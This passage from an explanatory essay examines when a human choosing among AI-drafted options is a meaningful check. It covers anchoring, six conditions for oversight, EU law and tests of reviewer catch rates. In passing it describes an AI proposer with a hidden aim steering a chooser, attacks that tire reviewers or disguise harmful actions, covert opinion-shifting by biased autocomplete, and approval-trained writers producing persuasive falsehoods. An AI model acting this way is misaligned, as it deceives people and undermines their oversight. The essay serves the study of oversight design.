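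The assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that the head teacher chose well if it sometimes repeats her view. Suppose one of two letters is better, she picks it 70% of the time, and the assistant picks it 80% of the time when it judges independently. If both judge independently and agree, they have a 90% chance of being right. If the assistant repeats her view half the time, that chance falls to 78%, and if it always repeats her view, the chance is 70%, the same as when she judges alone. She should therefore write her view down where the assistant can't read it, and tell the assistant facts, such as the funeral, without saying which letter she prefers.

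### Hearing the best case for each option

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the strongest argument for every option, because they found that the agent influenced analysts by arguing for only one side. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and analysts often didn't ask. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends a similar step that users can take now, giving the agent standing instructions to point out choices where they might reasonably decide otherwise and explain why.

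The trial did not test this remedy, because every analyst's agent argued for one side. It would probably help with choices like those in the trial, where people followed whichever good argument they heard. If the head teacher read fair cases both for defending the closure and for simply announcing it, she would at least notice that she had a decision to make.

It would help much less with a blind spot that she and the assistant share. The assistant could write an excellent case for letter D, praising its detail about new school places, without either of them realizing that the detail is false. The participants who reviewed a flawed analysis without AI had no trouble with its arguments, but they failed to compare its claims with the numbers. A proposer with a hidden aim could also steer her away from an option by writing a slightly weaker case for it, and she would have to know the subject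 well to notice.

### Hiding the ranking and warning the chooser

Showing the drafts in random order, without scores, should weaken anchoring on the assistant's ranking. The property study supports this, because the estate agents couldn't have followed a listed price they hadn't seen. Another study, mentioned in The Transmitter, also supports it. Fifty professionals read mammograms with and without a computer's marks, and the six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the marks.

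But the agent in the coin-flip trial exerted its influence through arguments, and hiding the ranking doesn't remove them. Letter C also contains arguments, in a fairly long defense of the closure that the head teacher has to read to judge the letter. Even a few words may be enough to influence someone. In experiments with more than 2,500 people, reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while a biased autocomplete suggested how to continue. Their opinions moved toward the bias without their noticing. *Science Advances* published the research, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

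The same experiments tested the easiest remedy, telling people about the bias. Warning participants beforehand did not stop the shift, and neither did explaining the bias afterwards. A notice above the head teacher's menu that the assistant may favor certain letters would therefore probably change little.

Hiding the ranking also has a drawback when the assistant is right. If it ranks a letter last because that letter contradicts the council's published rules, she would want to know. The assistant could let her read the four letters in random order and make a provisional pick, then show her its ranking and reasons. She would still get all of its information, and she would know which letter she preferred before the ranking and reasons could influence her.

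## Conditions for a meaningful check and how to test them

If the head teacher picks a letter before she sees the assistant's ranking, her judgment is at least her own. But her choice is a *meaningful check* only if it also improves outcomes when the assistant is wrong.

Without the reviewer, the assistant's top-ranked letter would go out. That letter is wrong if she could have got a better result by picking another letter, editing or refusing. The standard for "better" depends on what the check is meant to protect. For tone, it is her own considered view, and for the sentence about school places, it is the law. She may check tone well without being able to check legal claims, so "a person reviews every letter" means little until someone specifies which errors she is meant to catch.

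### Other reasons to let someone choose

Choosing among proposals can get a person a result they like better without catching any faults, as when a head teacher picks the best-written of four letters that all contain the same false sentence.

Choosing also makes someone accountable. If the head teacher signs letter D, parents can complain to her, which gives her a reason to read it carefully but doesn't teach her the law. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are morally responsible for a result only if they could affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. On this account, a reviewer who had no way of knowing about an error isn't morally responsible for it, even if she signed the form. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who has to justify every override in a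 report may let a doubtful output stand if she can't think of a good explanation.

Finally, a choice can matter to a person regardless of its effect. T. M. Scanlon's 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, distinguish several reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on one's own choices. One is that people's choices are often a good guide to what will satisfy them. A good enough predictor could replace the choice in that role. But a choice can also express something about the chooser, as when someone picks a present for a spouse. And a person who is denied a choice that others normally have may take this as a judgment that she isn't competent to make it.

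Perfect prediction would not remove those last two reasons, but neither is a basis for telling families that somebody has checked the letter.

### Six conditions

Suppose the assistant ranks letter B first because it has no information about the funeral. Letter B compares the closure to a death. The head teacher knows about the funeral and notices the comparison. She has half an hour, and she has read the letters before seeing the ranking. She can't edit them, but if she refuses all four, the council will send its standard letter, which is dull but harmless. The check works when she sends letter A, which doesn't make the comparison.

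Each row of the table changes this case so that one condition fails and the others still hold.

| Condition | What changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| She has information the assistant lacked or didn't use | She was away last week and hasn't heard about the funeral | She notices the comparison in B but has no reason to object |
| The options differ on it | All four letters and the council's letter make the same comparison | Whatever she does, the family reads it |
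| She recognizes the difference | The comparison is a line from a hymn. She knows which hymn the family chose but doesn't recognize the line | She reads B carefully and sends it |
| She judges independently | Before she reads, the assistant argues that grieving families find such language respectful | She would have rejected B on her own reading, but the argument persuades her |
| She can refuse and accept what follows | All four letters mention death, some more gently than others, and if she refuses, parents will learn of the closure from the local paper | She sends the gentlest, which still hurts the family |
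| She has time and attention | She has two minutes before a meeting | She sends B without reading it |

"Information" here includes facts, her taste and any change in what she wants. The first three conditions correspond to the residual, variety and recognition in the gain formula. The other three determine whether she can use what she knows.

All six conditions must hold at once, so the check can still be weak even when each one is fairly likely to hold. Suppose that in cases where the assistant is wrong, each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the ones above it in the table hold. All six then hold in 53% of those cases. If each holds 80% of the time instead, all six hold in only 26%.

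Some of the conditions can also lapse unnoticed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model answered questions better than either did alone. The people seemed to have done well partly because they relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. That works as long as they know things the model doesn't, and the advantage shrinks as models improve. An organization that tested its reviewers with one model would therefore have to test them again when it switched to a better one.

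Independence can fail even if the assistant offers no arguments, because a chooser who has seen the same evidence as the assistant may count it twice. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) describes MIT research that found people making this mistake.

Attackers can also target reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity treat approval fatigue as a central weakness of systems that ask permission for each action. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

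### How the conditions compare with the law

Sterz and colleagues give a shorter list. In their view, people oversee a system effectively if they have *causal power* (they can change what happens), *epistemic access* (they know enough about the risk and how to avert it), *self-control* (they can decide on a course of action and carry it out) and *fitting intentions* (they want to do the job properly). An overseer whose stop button doesn't work, or whose refusals everyone ignores, lacks causal power.

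Their last condition, which concerns the overseer's intentions, has no counterpart among the six. For example, someone who oversees university admissions might have everything in the table and use it to mark down applicants of a particular race. The head teacher's intentions help define what a good letter is when she chooses one for her own purposes, but if she is meant to protect the parents, the test has to cover her intentions too.

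Sterz and colleagues use their list to examine Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. A system that assigned children to schools could count as high-risk, though an assistant that drafts letters normally wouldn't.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacked | Part of epistemic access | No direct requirement |
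| Options that differ | Part of causal power | No direct requirement |
| Recognition | Epistemic access | Reviewers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Independence | Helps epistemic access | Reviewers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system |
| Refusal | Causal power | Reviewers can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| Time and attention | Self-control and epistemic access | Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support |
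| Good intentions | Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent |

The entry on independence is the weakest. Under Article 14, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. But warning people about a biased autocomplete didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. Sterz and colleagues consider the stronger measure of showing reviewers the system's output only after they have made up their own minds. They also point out that Article 14 mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input. The head teacher needs to know which of her emails the assistant has read so that she doesn't count them twice.

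The Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring. Organizations that plan to rely on Article 14 therefore need to check which date applies to their system.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender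 draws strongly on it, so having a person make the final decision doesn't always take the system outside Article 22.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organizations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act doesn't set a catch rate or any other threshold.

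Reviewers may also have formal authority but risk too much by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not hurt the careers of reviewers whose employers judge them by how many cases they get through. It also recommends training them on cases known to be wrong.

### Tests that reveal whether the conditions hold

The most direct test is to put known errors into a few drafts, count how many the chooser refuses or corrects, and intercept the rest before they do harm. The experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command worked this way.

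The planted faults should be of a kind that matters and about as rare as real ones, because people catch more errors when errors are common. But rare faults give imprecise results. If the head teacher catches 5 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. Even if she catches all 20 of 20, it could be as low as 86%.

A comparison between two groups also has to use the same faults for both. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had written their own rules approved a larger share of the excessive requests they saw than people with ordinary prompts did. But the rule writers saw only the requests that their rules sent to them, so the gap in approval rates doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful when prompted.

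*Choosing blind* tests whether the head teacher's choices are independent of the assistant's ranking. On a random half of the letters, she picks before seeing the ranking, and on the other half she sees it first. If she picks the assistant's top-ranked option 40% of the time when choosing blind and 75% of the time after seeing the ranking, then seeing it raises their agreement by 35 percentage points. This difference measures how much she defers, but someone has to check which of her picks were better to find out whether deferring is a mistake.

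Comparing the head teacher's picks with random ones tests whether the letters on a menu differ in quality and whether she can tell. A few parents score three letters from each menu without knowing how they were selected. One is the head teacher's pick, one is the assistant's favorite, and one is drawn at random and doesn't have to be sent. If her picks score no better than the random ones, either the letters are equally good or she can't see which are better. If her picks beat the random ones but not the assistant's favorites, she can recognize better letters, but her choices didn't improve on the assistant's.

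This test needs more letters than one person writes. If her picks are half a point better on average than the letters they are compared with, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the test needs about 60 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drafts are near-duplicates and the gain is only 0.16 points, it needs more than 600 in each group. A company with thousands of users could run the test easily.

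Recchia and colleagues recommend the comparison with the assistant's favorite, because an oversight method may look good and still do no better than accepting the model's answers. They gave 192 people hard questions, along with a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which gave no overall advantage but made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when they were wrong. So a chooser's confidence after checking isn't a substitute for measuring how often she is right.

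Reviewing the head teacher's overrides shows whether the information behind them was real. Suppose the assistant's favorite is wrong for 50 of 1,000 letters. She overrides it 60 times, and it is wrong in 20 of those cases. Reviewing the overrides would show that a third were justified. It would miss the 30 errors among the 940 letters she accepted, so somebody also has to review a random sample of those. A sample of 100 would contain about three errors. Both reviews are needed to estimate her catch rate, which here is 40% (20 of the 50 errors).

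None of these tests shows whether a refusal has any effect. To test that, she can refuse a harmless letter as a drill, then find out what the parents received.

### Why approval and override rates show little

Suppose another head teacher also overrides the assistant 60 times in 1,000 letters, but is right 45 times instead of 20. She catches 90% of the errors, yet both women's override rate is 6%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, and warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

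An experiment in screening ideas shows how misleading the rates can be. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged which of 48 health projects should go on to the next round, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. They made some decisions without AI advice, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the project, and some with both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Other judges rated the projects separately.

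| | No advice shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners passed the project | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Screeners agreed with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| How much higher judges rated passed projects than rejected ones for innovation | 0.15 points | 0.37 points | 0.31 points |

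The first column works like a blind choice, because the screeners couldn't see the advice. They agreed with it 54% of the time, not much more than the 46% expected by chance at the same pass rates. When they could see the advice, they agreed with it 73% of the time. Their decisions also got better, since the projects they passed stood out more clearly from the rest in the judges' ratings. The drop in disagreement was therefore not a sign of careless review.

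Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations lowered the overall override rate only from 27% to 25%, but the drop was larger when the AI recommended rejecting a project on subjective grounds, such as its general quality. Screeners overrode those recommendations 56% of the time without reasons and about 45% of the time with them.

The additional agreement didn't improve the decisions. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that screeners did better with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included reasons, and that the reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version, in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. There, the reasons suppressed "productive overrides" (correct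 rejections of bad advice) and led screeners to turn down more projects that an expert panel would have advanced.

Disagreement fell both times, but decisions improved only once. Distinguishing the two cases required the judges' separate ratings, not just the screeners' decisions. A current model would probably give better advice than GPT-4, but that would not make the override rate easier to interpret.

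In interviews afterwards, some of the screeners asked to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that this would take more time and effort for each project.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, a large system on the social network X, already combines proposals trained on approval with a live human decision. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI systems write notes too, while leaving the rating entirely to people.

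The scoring method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The product f(rater) × f(note) is the part of the rating that comes from a shared viewpoint. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose one note gets a rating of 1 from everyone on one side and 0 from everyone on the other, while a second note gets 0.8 from both sides. If 90% of the raters belong to the side that likes the first note, its simple average is 0.9, which beats the second note's 0.8. But the method attributes the first note's support to the raters' viewpoint and gives the second note the higher score.

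Li and colleagues also proposed training the AI writers on this process, which would still be approval training, but with a more demanding standard for approval. A reward model would predict how raters with different views would respond to a note, calculate the note's likely helpfulness score, and reward the writer for a high one.

They name four risks: AI writers might produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on a bland style that offends nobody, and there might be too many notes for people to rate.

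AI systems have been able to submit notes to Community Notes since September 2025. The team that runs Community Notes built the most active one, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in June 2026. One of its two writing models had extra training on what people had found helpful. Each model can write up to three drafts per post. A scoring model picks the best draft from each, and other models reject those that people are unlikely to rate as helpful. After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail.

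Even after this prediction, most of the notes aren't shown. From its largest feed, of 682,889 posts, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946 of those based on people's ratings. People rejected some of the other notes, while others got too few ratings. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and more than half of all undecided notes on the site have fewer.

Other AI writers show a similar pattern. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that people rated 13.07% of one system's notes as helpful, and that 84.7% of human writers had a lower share. The system was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings.

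Community Notes handles refusal and inattention well because X doesn't show a note that nobody rates. A bad note therefore stays hidden when tired raters do nothing, unlike a bad letter that goes out because a tired head teacher clicks "send". The post then stands without a note, which is usually tolerable, although a misleading post goes uncorrected.

The design also protects raters' time by tying the number of notes an AI writer may submit to its *hit rate*, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X showed but used only 22% of the ratings. So far, the design has handled the risk of overloading raters well. But the quota also rewards writers for predicting approval, which makes the risk of persuasive but inaccurate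 notes harder to dismiss.

People can also write their own notes, which can supply information the AI lacks. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had only human-written notes, and Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well on fast-moving or nuanced topics. Raters can also suggest changes to AI-written collaborative notes, which are a separate feature. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that the system readily replaces a version people rate as unhelpful but sets a very high bar for changing one they rate as helpful.

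Another 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative. But some people may have stopped trying to write notes because the Community Writer usually posts one first. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them at the end of that year, the number from everyone else had fallen by about 11%, and the number from human writers had fallen by more, because other AI systems wrote some of the rest. The 52% figure is from June, while the 86% rise runs to September, and any fall could have other causes. Still, this estimate is a reason to doubt that AI notes have simply been added to human ones. If human writers leave, raters will have fewer alternatives that differ from what the AI wrote.

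Recognition is the least certain condition. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree protects against notes that please only one side, but not against false claims that both sides find convincing. A writer trained on their ratings could learn to produce such claims without anybody intending it. Miller and colleagues measure success by whether people rated the notes as helpful, so their results can't show how often notes rated helpful are wrong.

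Checking approved notes for accuracy could show how many false ones get past the raters. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined. Experts could check random samples of the AI-written and human-written notes that X has shown, without knowing who wrote each one. To work out what share of false notes the raters stop, the experts would also have to check notes that X didn't show.
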